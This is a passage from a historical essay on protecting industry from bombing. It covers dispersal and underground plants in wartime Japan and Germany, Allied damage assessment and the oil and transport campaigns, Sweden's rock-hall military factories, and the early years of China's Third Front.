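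The Survey named the continuing effects of dispersal as the main limit on airframe production in July 1945. Engine makers could not fully use their small stocks of special steel, partly because the underground and dispersed plants they had begun in the spring were still unfinished. So Japan suffered much of the disruption of going underground while getting very little production from the new sites.

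Japan's output would still have fallen sharply without dispersal. The Survey estimated that the loss of imports alone would have reduced total war production by 40 to 50 per cent from its 1944 peak by August 1945. If airframe production had been any higher in July, the factories would have run out of aluminium. The blockade would therefore soon have prevented part of the output that Japan lost through dispersal.

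Japan's experience with suppliers was more mixed than its experience with moving factories. Okazaki found that aircraft production at Mitsubishi's Nagoya works grew as the company bought parts from more suppliers over a wider area, much as outsourcing had helped in Germany. But many small suppliers were concentrated in the large cities, so production spread among them was still easy to destroy. Plants with fewer than 250 workers produced half of Tokyo's industrial output, and the incendiary raids of 1945 severely damaged them. The Survey listed the loss of Tokyo's small parts makers among the limits on radar and radio production.

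Dispersal saved some of Japan's machines. *The All-Out B-29 Attack* records raids in June and July 1945 that destroyed empty buildings at Kawasaki's Akashi plant and wrecked a Sumitomo propeller factory after most of its machine tools had been moved out. By then the Americans were directing part of their bombing at factories that no longer mattered, but many of the machines had not yet started work at their new sites.

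## What protection the moves bought

Germany lost production of thousands of aircraft by moving its factories, but the moves made the industry much harder to destroy. The Allies had to find a plant before they could bomb it, and its machines often still worked after a hit. But surviving plants still needed coal, electricity and parts to operate, and the moves did little to protect those supplies.

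### Losing sight of the industry

From the summer of 1943, a group of British and American specialists called the Jockey Committee met weekly to rank German aircraft targets. They worked from folders that described what went on in each building of a plant, how much it produced and which other plants relied on it. German officials later told the US Strategic Bombing Survey that the accuracy of Allied information had amazed them.

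The general dispersal order of February 1944 gradually made these folders obsolete. The Survey thought Allied intelligence stayed reasonably good for another month or two, but after the summer, analysts could seldom make out more than the main outlines of any group of plants. Low-flying reconnaissance aircraft could have found more of the new sites, but German fighters and guns usually made low flights impractical. The aircraft division doubted the Allies still knew enough by then to attack the industry on a large scale.

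Messerschmitt's forest factories stayed hidden even though the Allies found the jets built there. Photo interpreters noticed that the Germans were using the Autobahn as a runway, and Allied fighters destroyed many Me 262s standing half hidden beside it. The Eighth Air Force also bombed Messerschmitt targets at Leipheim and Schwäbisch Hall, both near forest factories. But nobody traced the aircraft back to the factories, and Gilbert reports that no reconnaissance photograph revealed the factories. They had to stay hidden for only a few months, so they are weaker evidence for a longer war.

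An aeronautical research institute near Brunswick, with wind tunnels and laboratories in the woods around an airport, was never bombed during the war. The Survey mentions it alongside the forest factories, but the trees may have done little to protect it. The Allies did not target the aircraft companies' design offices, and they may have had no plans to bomb the institute either.

Ordinary dispersal was tested more severely. In July and August 1944, American bombers dropped 15,840 tons of bombs on the aircraft industry, up from 9,750 tons in February and March, yet fighter production kept rising until September. The Survey noted that dispersal had by then made the targets much less valuable. Spare capacity and the stock of half-finished work also helped keep output up.

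### Damaged buildings and surviving machines

Most German aircraft factories had steel frames. A 500-pound bomb would blow off part of the roof, dig a crater in the floor and damage equipment within a few yards, but the building usually stayed up unless the bomb hit a girder or column. Repair crews could replace the missing roof in a few days. Saur estimated that by March 1944 the raids had damaged up to 75 per cent of the buildings at the airframe plants they hit, but no more than 30 per cent of the machines and tools. Engine makers relied more heavily on machine tools. Werner, the head of their main committee, reported in September 1944 that bombing had destroyed only about 5 per cent of these tools.

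Heavy machines often survived even when a building collapsed on them, and workers could usually get them running again fairly soon after clearing the rubble. Fire did more harm because it ruined electric motors and control gear, and a large fire could destroy even the heaviest equipment. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that, ton for ton, incendiary bombs did more damage to airframe and engine production than high explosive. Yet only 29 per cent of the tonnage that the Eighth Air Force dropped on the industry was incendiary, so the machines survived partly because of the Allies' choice of bombs.

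Many engine plants were also protected by their multi-storey reinforced-concrete buildings. Incendiaries burned on the roof without doing damage, and 500-pound bombs usually got no further than the top two floors. Only much heavier bombs were effective, and at the Henschel works in Kassel and the BMW works in Munich they brought the upper floors down on the machine tools.

Some equipment was fragile and hard to replace. Engine makers needed test stands with elaborate instruments, which could take months to repair. One bomb, dropped on a target of opportunity, hit the chamber where Daimler-Benz tested a new engine under high-altitude conditions, and the damage helped delay the engine's use in the Me 109.

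Rock gave the best protection. The Eighth Air Force listed 18 attacks on plants making jet engines or their components, but these did little damage because so much of the jet programme had moved underground. The bombs that fell above Goldfisch did no serious damage inside the mine. This makes the Survey's view that the Mittelwerk was almost invulnerable plausible, though no raid tested the Mittelwerk itself.

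### Why the Allies underestimated production

After a raid, Allied photo interpreters wrote up to three reports. They based the first on pictures taken during the attack and finished it within 24 hours of getting them. The later reports used reconnaissance photographs taken after the smoke had cleared. These clearly showed missing roofs, but not whether the machines underneath still worked.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey later checked the reports on the ground. At engine plants, its teams rated half of the estimates of building damage as good and a quarter as poor. They rated half of the estimates of equipment damage as poor at engine plants, and more than 60 per cent as poor at airframe plants. The teams usually found only light damage to the machines in severely damaged buildings.

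The Allies' production estimates for 1944 went badly wrong as a result. The table compares them with German records, as monthly averages.

| | Single-engine fighters: estimate | Single-engine fighters: actual | All aircraft: estimate | All aircraft: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 1941 | 325 | 244 | 1,575 | 880 |
| Second half of 1941 | 360 | 232 | 1,725 | 870 |
| First half of 1942 | 410 | 323 | 1,820 | 1,115 |
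| Second half of 1942 | 435 | 434 | 1,880 | 1,341 |
| First half of 1943 | 595 | 753 | 2,030 | 1,985 |
| Second half of 1943 | 645 | 851 | 2,115 | 2,172 |
| First half of 1944 | 655 | 1,581 | 1,870 | 2,811 |

Allied estimates of German aircraft output were far too high before the heavy bombing began. In 1943 the estimated totals were within 3 per cent of actual output, but partly because errors cancelled out. The estimates for single-engine fighters were already more than 20 per cent too low. In the first half of 1944, German output rose by 639 aircraft a month while the Allied estimate fell by 245. Single-engine fighters accounted for nearly all of the gap.

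The error in the estimate for January to June 1944 probably came mainly from Allied mistakes about how badly the raids had damaged the industry and how quickly it could recover, rather than from hidden factories. For much of that time the Allies still had a reasonably good idea of where the industry was. The Survey blamed the mistakes on misread photographs, unreliable informants and a natural tendency among those assessing the raids to overrate the destruction.

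The Survey also cites an Allied estimate of 22,440 aircraft for all of 1944, when the true figure was 39,807. This probably repeats the same mistake, because 22,440 is exactly twelve times the monthly estimate for the first half of the year.

These errors helped German factories recover. The Jockey Committee relied largely on the damage reports when it took targets off its list, so a plant that looked wrecked could gain time. German managers dreaded a second raid before they had dug their machines out of the debris, but it often did not come. Of 130 aircraft targets, American bombers attacked 47 only once and another 30 only twice.

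The underestimate may also have helped the Allies. Gilbert wondered whether they would have invaded France on schedule if they had known how many fighters Germany was building. Germany did not have enough trained pilots to fly them, but Allied commanders might still have hesitated.

### When transport failed

Scattered factories relied mainly on the railways, so dispersal made the aircraft industry more dependent on them. Rivers and canals carried 21 to 26 per cent of German freight, and commercial road transport less than 3 per cent. The Reichsbahn, the state railway, was well maintained and had spare capacity, but the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that it had taken no important steps to prepare for air attack.

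Heavy attacks on the railways of western Germany began in September 1944. They especially harmed dispersed industry because its shipments were small. Parts and half-finished goods seldom filled a train, so railway workers had to sort the wagons in marshalling yards and make up trains for each destination. The yards were among the main targets, and the Survey found that these small shipments were disrupted first.

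Bombers also cut the Dortmund-Ems and Mittelland canals on 23 September, stopping through water traffic from the Ruhr, the main coal and steel district, to the north coast and central Germany. By 14 October the Rhine was impassable at Cologne, where a bomb had set off a demolition charge that the Germans had placed on a bridge. No more coal could reach southern Germany by water.

Coal made up about 40 per cent of rail traffic. At the beginning of 1944 the railway division at Essen, which handled most of the Ruhr's coal, provided 21,400 coal wagons a day. After the September raids it provided 12,000, and by January 1945 about 9,000. The railways began to seize coal for their own locomotives, but their stocks still fell from 18 days' supply in October to less than five days' in February. By March, the transport shortage had left locomotives in southern Germany idle for lack of fuel, which made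 the shortage worse.

The propeller and landing-gear maker VDM grew from one plant in 1934 to about 19 scattered factories in 1945. The Survey found that its output of propeller blades and landing-gear wheels rose throughout the bombing and dispersal, and fell seriously only when transport began to fail in the last months of the war.

The effect was slower in some industries. Total German output held up fairly well through November and then fell sharply. Tank makers had also dispersed, yet their output reached its wartime peak in December 1944, at 1,854 tanks and other armoured vehicles. Stocks probably explain much of the delay, since the Survey found that some industries still had plenty of steel at the end of the war. A dispersed industry with large stocks could keep going for months after the railways began to break down, but not indefinitely. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes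 that the transport collapse strangled Germany's dispersal programmes.

### Oil plants that could not scatter

Germany made most of its aviation gasoline from coal, in 13 synthetic oil plants that were too large and complex to break up and move easily. The Allies first attacked the plants on 12 May 1944, attacked again on 28 May, and began the main campaign after the Normandy landings. By July they had hit every major plant. The US Strategic Bombing Survey gives these figures for monthly output.

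| | All synthetic plants (tons) | Aviation gasoline (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 310,000 (average) | 175,000 (April) |
| June 1944 | 107,000 | – |
| July 1944 | – | 30,000 |
| September 1944 | 17,000 | 5,000 |

By September, the plants' total output had fallen to about 5 per cent of its earlier level, and their aviation gasoline output to 3 per cent. Output recovered somewhat in November and December but never came close to its old level.

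Speer's ministry responded much as it had to the raids on aircraft and ball bearings, by putting one man, Edmund Geilenberg, in charge and giving him first claim on workers and materials. Geilenberg used as many as 350,000 men to repair the plants, disperse what they could and build new ones underground. By comparison, the whole German airframe industry employed about 425,000 people that October. The repairs were very fast, but the dispersed and underground plants were still unfinished when the war ended.

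The largest plant, Leuna, illustrates the contest between bombing and repair. The raid of 12 May shut it down, and several thousand men had it partly running again in about ten days. After the raid of 28 May it restarted within a week and reached 75 per cent of capacity by early July. Two more raids that month each stopped it for two or three days. It recovered to 53 per cent after the first and only 35 per cent after the second. Further attacks kept it closed from late July until mid-October. It reached 28 per cent in November and ran at about 15 per cent from January until nearly the end of the war. Over the whole period it averaged 9 per cent.

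Leuna had a highly effective smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe, so keeping it out of production took a large bombing effort. The Allies flew 6,552 bomber sorties against it and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs, about a fifth of the tonnage they dropped on the entire aircraft industry during the war. Most of these bombs missed. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, a close study of three major oil plants suggested that perhaps 3 per cent of the bombs dropped hit anything they could damage.

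Aircraft production survived while oil production failed partly because only aircraft production could scatter, but also because the Allies attacked oil much harder. They aimed about 220,000 tons of bombs at oil targets, compared with about 91,000 tons at the aircraft industry. They also returned to oil targets more often. Leuna never had more than about six weeks between attacks in 1944, whereas Schweinfurt's ball-bearing plants had four months to recover after the October 1943 raid. Even large fixed plants might have survived a less persistent campaign.

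The lack of fuel also made protecting aircraft factories less valuable. Many of the factories survived, but there was too little fuel to fly the aircraft they made. From May 1944 Germany used more oil than it produced, and six months later it had practically exhausted its stocks. The air force cut pilot training, and manufacturers shortened the final running-in of new engines from two hours to half an hour. In January 1945 the gasoline shortage led Germany to stop building almost all aircraft except jets.

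### Which target mattered most

The US Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report called the attack on transport the decisive blow that completely disorganised the German economy. Gilbert, who had worked on the Survey, soon disagreed. He considered the oil shortage the most serious single factor in Germany's collapse and thought the strategic bombing of transport had not been especially successful. He argued that much of the visible wreckage came from attacks supporting the advancing armies, and that large gangs of workers could quickly repair a marshalling yard. In December 1944 the Germans ran more than a thousand trains through some of the worst-bombed yards to prepare their Ardennes offensive.

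*The Army Air Forces in World War II* largely explains this disagreement. The Allies had bombed the railways mainly to stop German troops from reaching the front, and they usually failed. German troops continued to move more or less on schedule until very late in the war, while industry in western Germany began to suffer almost immediately. Gilbert acknowledged that the Germans had sacrificed civilian freight to move the trains for the Ardennes, so his example is good evidence that bombed yards could still handle military traffic, but little evidence about whether they could keep factories supplied.

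The Allies aimed about 876,000 tons of bombs at land transport, four times as much as at oil, although many of the transport attacks were meant to help the armies. Both campaigns had grave effects, but the loss of transport affected dispersed factories more directly, because they could not finish aircraft without trains. A lack of fuel made the aircraft of little use once they were built.

Electric power is harder to judge because the Allies never attacked it systematically. American air planners ranked it fourth among possible target systems in September 1942, but Allied intelligence believed Germany had a well-developed grid that could make up for losses in one area with power from another. The Survey found that this was wrong and the power supply had been precarious from the start of the war. Göring and Speer said after the war that the power stations had been highly vulnerable, and Gilbert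 thought the Allies had missed a chance to paralyse German industry.

Bombing the power stations would probably have been a large undertaking. The Survey calculated that destroying five large stations would have removed only 8 per cent of generating capacity. To remove almost 40 per cent, the Allies would have had to destroy 45 stations, more than three times the number of main synthetic oil plants. The Survey thought damaged stations would have been slow to repair, which would have reduced the need for repeated raids. But it found that no single attack permanently stopped any indispensable German industry. Power was probably a good target, but the claim that it was the best one rests on calculations and on what defeated officials said later.

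### The displaced weak point

All three candidates supplied many other industries. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that German leaders worried far more about attacks on basic industries and services than on arms factories. Protecting one stage of production moves the weak point to whatever that stage depends on.

The Allies did not attack Ford's truck factory in Cologne, but its output fell sharply in late 1944 because bombing had destroyed its suppliers and damaged its power supply. Steel production in the Ruhr fell by 80 per cent between June and December 1944. Some bombs damaged furnaces and rolling mills, but the raids did most of their harm by cutting off electricity, gas, water and transport.

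The synthetic rubber plant at Hüls lost output both to direct bombing and to attacks on its suppliers. In June 1943 the Eighth Air Force bombed the plant and closed it for a month, and it needed seven months to return to full production. Hüls made its rubber with gas from oil plants in the Ruhr, so when bombers stopped those plants in the summer of 1944, its output fell substantially again. The largest rubber plant, at Schkopau, lost its production because it depended on hydrogen from Leuna.

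The Allies had not planned this damage to rubber production, because their analysts did not understand how closely the oil, chemical and rubber industries were connected. They also missed some of the narrowest bottlenecks, including the pump factory at Jenbach. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* mentions another, the five plants that made ethyl fluid, an additive for high-grade gasoline. Destroying them would probably have been catastrophic for Germany.

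An attacker who does not know which supplier is critical can still do great damage by bombing services that every factory uses, as the Allies did with the railways. But this takes many bombs and almost complete freedom to return and bomb again. The Survey concluded that camouflage, smoke screens, dispersal and underground factories had all helped Germany to some extent, but that none was really effective without control of the air. Germany, however, faced an enemy that could bomb the same targets for months. These measures might have been enough against a shorter campaign, since German fighter production kept rising for about six months after the general order to disperse.

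## Sweden's military plants in rock, built in peacetime

Germany tried to put its factories underground in little more than a year, while under attack, using prisoners and whatever caves and mines it could find. Sweden had more time, could choose its rock and paid its workers. It stayed neutral in the Second World War and the Cold War, and no enemy bombed its underground plants. But builders started two of the best-known sites in 1942 and 1943, when Germany already occupied neighbouring Norway and Denmark, and finished both after the war.

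### Why Sweden dug, and why it could

*Centrala flygverkstaden Arboga* (Larsson, 2024), which draws on archives and the memories of former employees, traces the air force workshop at Arboga, in central Sweden, to an expansion of the air force that began in 1936. In August 1941 the air force commander told the government that a new central workshop was unavoidable, and by the end of October a committee had proposed four towns. The workshop was to be built inside a hill and have an airfield, so the planners could look for a suitable hill.

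Lars de Jounge of Sandvik Steel explained Sweden's wider reasons for building underground to an American audience in 1959. His talk, printed in O'Sullivan's *Proceedings of the Second Protective Construction Symposium* (1959), mentions that the country was close to the Iron Curtain, wanted as a neutral to depend on nobody, and had to import all its coal, oil and gas. Sweden also had a large mining industry, with many people who knew how to blast rock. After 1945, nuclear weapons gave it another reason to build underground.

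Most Swedish rock halls lie in gneiss and granite, hard rocks that can often stand without a lining. *Planning of Rooms and Tunnels in Solid Rocks*, from the Geological Survey of Sweden, rates gneiss as generally better than granite, and coarse-grained granite as better than fine-grained. Builders dug halls up to 25 metres (82 feet) wide in the best gneiss, although the examples given are power stations rather than factories. An engineer from an American power company estimated at the 1959 symposium that a tunnel cost 25 to 60 per cent more to excavate if it needed support.

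### Four sites

| | Linköping | Arboga | Trollhättan | Muskö |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Aircraft manufacture | Aircraft repair and assembly | Aircraft engines | Warship and submarine repair |
| Construction | 1943–45 | 1942–46 | First part ready 1951, extended 1956 | 1950–69 |
| Floor area in rock | Over 20,000 m² | About 28,000 m² | 9,000 m² | About 52,000 m² |
| Rock removed | About 146,000 m³ | About 300,000 m³ | – | About 1.5 million tons |
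| Depth | Just over 30 m | – | – | – |
| Cost | – | 9.5 million kronor (budget) | – | – |

The four sites together have about 1.2 million square feet of floor space, roughly as much as the Mittelwerk rocket factory alone. Sweden's programme was impressive for a country of seven million people, but its individual factories were not unusually large.

The aircraft maker Saab dug an underground factory directly beneath its existing plant at Linköping. It had sheet-metal, machining and drop-hammer workshops, as well as kitchens, canteens and offices, and about 1,000 people could work there on each shift. Each person on a shift had about 215 square feet, one and a half times what Daimler-Benz had planned at Goldfisch, even assuming that the workers there were split into two equal shifts.

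After the Second World War, the engine maker later known as Volvo Flygmotor decided to add a bombproof workshop at Trollhättan. *GKN (Volvo Flygmotor)*, a description of the works by the local council, reports that the escalator down to the workshop was Europe's longest when it opened in 1951.

The Muskö base, south of Stockholm, is the largest of the four. The government inquiry report *Muskövarvet* (Musköutredningen, 2002) describes five blocks inside the hill, joined by tunnels. The designers divided the base so that work could continue if an attack damaged one block. Two dry docks are each 150 metres long, 15 metres wide and 24 metres high. A third, mainly for submarines, is 120 metres long and can hold two vessels. Another hall can hold six 400-ton ships out of the water.

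### Digging the Arboga workshop

Parliament approved the Arboga site in June 1942. Lennart Hägglund, the engineer in charge of the digging, arrived that November with a carload of drawings and found a ploughed field. The two construction firms behind the project would not lend him machines, so he had to buy everything or have it made. Blasting began in April 1943.

Hägglund's crews drove a main tunnel into the hill and opened side tunnels from it as they went. They blasted the tunnels in turn, with one shift a day drilling and two clearing rock. The side tunnels had a cross-section of about 90 square metres, and each blast usually advanced them by 4 to 4.5 metres. Trains carried the rock to a tip about 2.5 kilometres away. Their locomotives had tank engines that ran on wood gas because fuel was scarce.

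The crews removed 450 to 490 cubic metres of rock a day. At the lower rate, 300,000 cubic metres would take about 22 months of daily work, which matches the time from the first blasting to February 1945, when most of the work was finished. Drilling was slow by later standards. Hard-metal drill bits were about to come into use, but Hägglund's steel drills wore out after drilling about 80 centimetres, and two smiths worked full time to recondition them.

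Hägglund also found a quicker way to check that the tunnels were the right size. Surveyors normally built scaffolding and measured by hand, which took about two and a half days' labour for each cross-section. He wanted a cross-section every two metres, so he projected a narrow band of light around the tunnel wall and photographed it next to a four-metre rod. An enlargement showed the exact outline to scale.

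Workers at Arboga could refuse Hägglund's terms, unlike the prisoners in Germany. The state power company had been paying crews 2.50 kronor per cubic metre for drilling and blasting. Hägglund thought this encouraged them to take on more men who each did less, and he eventually cut the rate to one krona, after strikes and secret blockades. A national dispute in the engineering industry stopped work in February 1945, and managers did not expect the workshop to be ready until about six months after the strike ended.

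The workforce grew from about 350 to 650. Hägglund recalled that insurance calculations had led him to expect eight deaths. One man died, when a wagon tipped the wrong way and dropped a boulder on him. By comparison, the conversion of the Mittelwerk tunnels had killed roughly one prisoner in three.

Even so, Arboga was built in a hurry. The contractors faced a penalty of about 80,000 kronor for each day's delay, in the money of 1984, when Hägglund gave his account. To save time, they let concrete harden for only 28 hours before moving the formwork for the next section, and the air force's inspectors agreed to overlook it. Hägglund's story is more believable because it reflects badly on him.

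The workshop began repairing J 22 fighters in January 1945 in a hall on the surface, while work on the rock continued. It officially opened in August 1945, and the rock work finished in April 1946, almost four years after parliament's decision. Linköping took two years and nine months to build. If Germany had matched Linköping's pace from September 1943, when it began looking for underground space in earnest, its first large purpose-built factories would have opened in about the middle of 1946.

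### An inner building inside the rock

Bare rock drips and pieces can fall from it, so builders usually put up a complete inner building with its own roof, a few feet from the cavern wall. Water can run down the gap to drains without reaching the machines. At Arboga the contractors cast concrete pillars, floors and vaults inside the tunnels as soon as there was room.

Damp had ruined precision machines in several German mines. Saab wanted its underground plant to be one of the healthiest workplaces in Sweden and supplied it with fresh air through a system meant to withstand a gas attack. Saab's staff also had clocks that showed the weather outside. The TIME magazine report *Sweden* (1958) describes a typical cave factory where the air changed four times an hour and false windows showed painted landscapes.

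American researchers who studied windowless workplaces, including Swedish underground plants, concluded that working in them need not reduce output. But according to Saab, many employees thought it much nicer to work above ground. Company histories and magazine reports are unlikely to dwell on damp or breakdowns, so how long the plants lasted is better evidence of how well they worked. Saab did not convert its underground workshop to storage until about 2000.

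Heat is a harder problem than damp, because people, lights, motors and generators all give it off. Bradley Peavy, of the US National Bureau of Standards, told the 1959 symposium that underground American military sites produced 4 to 15 million British thermal units of heat an hour, or about 1.2 to 4.4 megawatts. Removing that heat with outside air would require large shafts, which could let in blast and contamination.

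The rock can absorb some of the heat if it starts out cool. Peavy proposed sending chilled air through the gap around the inner building in normal times to keep the rock cold for an emergency. In one example, he calculated that rock at 52°F could absorb about 7 watts per square foot of floor for 20 days. That might be enough for offices and dormitories, but rooms that produced more heat would still need mechanical cooling.

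Water can absorb heat faster. In one American test, an underground reservoir of 1.5 million gallons took in about 1.8 megawatts for 117 hours and warmed from 50°F to about 101°F, roughly the limit for air-conditioning equipment. The surrounding rock absorbed only 11 per cent of the heat. Reservoirs could make up 30 per cent or more of the digging at a site, so cooling could greatly increase the cost of excavation. Muskö had an easier solution because it could use seawater, which it runs through heat exchangers.

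Muskö also has the services that the Goldfisch managers wanted. All five blocks have reserve power, and the base has its own waterworks, a deep reserve well and a sewage treatment plant. Fresh air comes in mainly through the transport tunnels, so vehicles there normally run on electricity. The ventilation in the docks can cope with engine tests and fires.

Entrances are a weak point because blast can travel down a tunnel. According to TIME, Swedish designers ran a straight tunnel past the protected space and out at another entrance, hoping that a shock wave would pass through. They set the 50-ton main doors at an angle to the tunnel and put cavities in its walls to draw off some of the force. An underground air force hangar at Säve, near Gothenburg, covered more than 22,000 square metres and took five years to build, according to Aeroseum's *The construction of the Mountain*. Subterranea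 Britannica, a British society that studies underground sites, reports that the hangar had 90-tonne doors and a curved approach ramp designed to deflect blast.

### The price of building in rock

Good figures for the cost of these plants are scarce. Parliament cut the Arboga budget from 10.25 million kronor to 9.5 million because the town had agreed to provide housing. That was the planned cost rather than the final one, and it seems to have covered the whole workshop, including surface buildings, so it does not give a cost per square metre of rock hall.

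TIME reported that the Swedes had often found it cheaper to build underground, counting both construction and maintenance, but gave no figures. De Jounge reported that excavating a huge water tunnel for the Stornorrfors power station cost $2.45 per cubic yard, or $3.15 for the upper part alone, before administrative costs. At those prices, digging out Saab's factory would have cost about $470,000 to $600,000, or between $2 and $3 per square foot of floor. The true figure was probably higher because smaller halls are less efficient to dig. Excavation was also only part of the job.

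American defence planners of the 1950s had more complete estimates. In this table, 100 stands for the cost of the same plant above ground.

| | Precision factory | Chemical plant | Storage depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building in an existing mine | 119 | 134 | 78 |
| Building in newly dug rock | 144 | 160 | 151 |
| Running costs in an existing mine | 102 | 104 | 98 |
| Running costs in newly dug rock | 103 | 106 | 99 |

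These are estimates, not measurements from paired plants. They suggest that TIME's claim was true of storage in old mines but not of factories. De Jounge's examples of economical underground building were a power station and wine cisterns, neither of which needs a factory's floor space, lighting and ventilation.

A premium of 44 per cent for a precision factory is far below the premium Messerschmitt paid at Kematen. But Messerschmitt's officials compared Kematen with cheap wooden sheds, while the American planners compared underground plants with permanent factories.

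The premium also applies only when a state needs a new factory anyway. Replacing one that already works means paying the full 144. The United States considered moving its existing war industry underground but gave up the idea in 1948. According to *U.S. War Plants Will Not Go Underground*, a newspaper report from that year, General Jacob Devers called it "not economically feasible" and military leaders preferred to decentralise. The move would have taken 10 to 13 years. Sweden, by contrast, was expanding its air force and needed another workshop whether or not it went into rock.

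### How much protection Sweden got

These plants were never bombed. According to the inquiry, Muskö was designed to withstand a nuclear attack. But when builders were digging it, even specialists did not fully understand what a nuclear explosion would do to a cavern. A group of scientists who met alongside the 1959 symposium found a "great gap" in what they knew about the ground directly beneath a surface explosion. Swedish designers could allow for this uncertainty with more rock and stronger doors, but they could not test whether that was enough.

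A state that hardens its industry early has more time to build, but has to guess what weapons it will face. Sites dug to withstand the bombs of 1943 faced the threat of much larger ones in the 1950s. The Linköping plant had just over 30 metres of overburden, less than the Mittelwerk. The ball-bearing maker SKF dug workshops in the rock at Gothenburg during the Second World War, but according to Subterranea Britannica, they came to seem vulnerable to nuclear attack during the Cold War.

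During the war, SKF kept its factory above ground and used these rock workshops as an air-raid shelter, not for production. Ball bearings were so valuable that civilian pilots flew them from Sweden to Britain in fast Mosquito aircraft.

De Jounge exaggerated in telling the Americans that Sweden had put complete aircraft manufacturing underground when the war began. Saab's underground factory did not open until December 1945, and it lay beneath a conventional plant that remained in use. The air force built the J 22 fighter itself, assembling it in a rented hangar at Stockholm's Bromma airport. One firm made the steel frame and a furniture company supplied the plywood skin. Arboga took over only the last 18 of the 198 aircraft.

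The other workshops at Trollhättan stayed on the surface, and in the 1950s the company built new engine test houses there in solid concrete. Test equipment had been among the hardest things to replace in bombed German engine plants, so an attack on Trollhättan might have left the machine tools intact but stopped the company from testing finished engines.

### After the Cold War

The underground factories lost much of their purpose after 1990. Säve's hangar became an aviation museum, and a civil defence bunker in Stockholm became a data centre. Staff still work in Trollhättan's workshop, which they reach by a long escalator.

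Muskö was harder to adapt. The navy's fleet was shrinking, and the inquiry of 2001–02 looked for a company to take over the repair yard. The government's property agency had judged that the yard had no market value. The dock entrances were so low and narrow that the only civilian ships that could use them were small ones, and the interested buyers wanted guaranteed naval orders. The yard had high fixed costs and was working about 300,000 hours a year, though it could have handled at least 400,000.

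The five blocks added to the expense because they shared some of their air, power and water in peacetime, although they were designed to work independently in war. The armed forces therefore could not close off the parts they no longer needed and had to keep paying for them. The American estimates put running costs only a few per cent above those of a surface plant, but they do not account for a plant in rock losing much of its work.

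The inquiry could not sell the yard and recommended keeping it in the armed forces. In 2004 the navy moved its ships to other bases, but by 2019 it had brought Muskö back into use, according to StrategyPage's *Support* (2019). Old Salt Blog's *Swedish Navy Returns to Once-Secret Muskö Underground Naval Base* reports that the navy's headquarters was returning too, because of a perceived threat from Russia. It quotes Niklas Granholm, an analyst at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, who said that only Muskö offered enough protection against some of the weapons Russia could use.

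## China's Third Front: moving industry into the mountains

China tried to build a second industrial base in its interior, with steelworks, coal mines, railways and arms factories that could supply a war if the coast was lost. This programme, the Third Front, was far larger than Sweden's, which put a handful of military plants into rock. Meyskens (2020), in *Mao's Third Front*, estimates that it took about 15 million workers. It began in 1964 and lost its priority in the 1970s, and it was so secret that the *People's Daily* did not print its name until January 1978.

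### Why Mao wanted a rear base

In April 1964 the General Staff reported that most Chinese industry was in 14 large coastal cities, exposed to air raids or a nuclear strike. Mao Zedong responded in May by proposing to divide the country into three fronts. The First Front covered the coast and parts of the north-west, and the Second lay behind the coast. The Third, at first in the south-west, would hold a base of heavy industry that the country could retreat to. In June Mao added that every province should have its own arms industry in its own hills, an arrangement later called the Small Third Front.

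China had reason to feel isolated. It had fought the United States in Korea and had fought India on their shared border, and its former ally the Soviet Union had become an enemy. But Mao's colleagues were still repairing the damage from the Great Leap Forward, an industrial drive that had ended in a famine that killed about 30 million people, and they wanted a five-year plan that put food, clothing and the coastal economy first. *The Third Front* (Naughton, 1988) cites an early version that gave 70 per cent of investment to coastal areas and 20 per cent to inland regions. The leaders firmly backed Mao's Third Front proposal only in August 1964, when the Gulf of Tonkin incident led the United States to bomb North Vietnam.

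Historians disagree about how far fear of war explains the decision. Naughton described the Third Front as a response to an outside threat and said that China's leaders broadly supported it. Meyskens argues that Mao used international tension to overcome his colleagues' resistance and may also have wanted to revive rapid industrialisation. If Meyskens is right, the size of the programme is a poor guide to how much protection Chinese planners thought they needed.

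On 12 August, Premier Zhou Enlai approved a steelworks at Panzhihua in Sichuan, coal mines in Guizhou and three railways to connect the south-western provinces. A week later, senior officials called for an end to new industrial projects in 15 large cities. New plants were to be built in the mountains, and existing factories, universities and research institutes were to move there too. As fear of a Soviet attack grew later in the decade, construction shifted mainly to the north-west.

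### The siting rule

*Industrialization from Scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2017) translates the planners' rule as saying that plants should be "dispersed, hidden, close to the mountains, and when necessary, in caves". A plant that fully followed the rule was relocated, dispersed, concealed and hardened.

A plant also needed a railway, which is hard to build in mountains. Fan and Zou's data show that planners compromised by giving more weight to railways than to steep terrain. In the 73 prefectures they studied (districts between a province and a county in size), large and medium-sized factories employed an average of 1.1 per cent of each prefecture's workers in 1985. That share was about one percentage point higher in prefectures one standard deviation closer to a railway that existed or was under construction in 1962, but only about 0.3 points higher where the land was one standard deviation steeper.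 Most of the plants therefore stood along a few railway lines, which would have helped an enemy to find them and cut off their supplies.

The search for a site for the Second Automobile Works shows how strictly planners could apply the rule. They first chose Xiangxi, in western Hunan, because it had mountains and a railway under construction. As the rule became more extreme, the search team worried that Xiangxi's valleys were not steep enough. After learning that another planned railway would cross the mountains of Hubei, the team chose Shiyan, where deeper valleys gave better protection from air attack.

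The works spread over several of these valleys. The distances were much shorter than in Germany, where some subassemblies had travelled several hundred miles, but the layout still split one production process among separate sites. Naughton (2024), in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years*, writes that the factory produced very few trucks there. Yet the best workers at the First Automobile Works in Changchun, until then China's only real car and truck maker, competed to go to Shiyan, and some of the country's most advanced machinery went there too. Naughton points out that using such good workers and machines made the programme more costly than the numbers of people and the prices of machines suggest.

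### Panzhihua and its railway

Panzhihua was close to a large ore deposit, an economic advantage that many Third Front sites lacked. Surveyors had found the deposit during the war with Japan, when the Chinese government of the time retreated to the south-west and took factories with it. Mao was so committed to the Third Front that he offered his own salary if money ran short and said people could ride donkeys if there was no road.

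The steelworks at Panzhihua needed a railway, so builders laid a line from Chengdu to Kunming through extremely rugged country. It opened in 1970, and 2,100 workers died building it. Engineers then had to rebuild many sections because of design errors, and according to Naughton the line rarely carried passengers in the 1980s and 1990s. When China later modernised the route, it abandoned about a quarter of the original track, and trains on the new line bypass Panzhihua.

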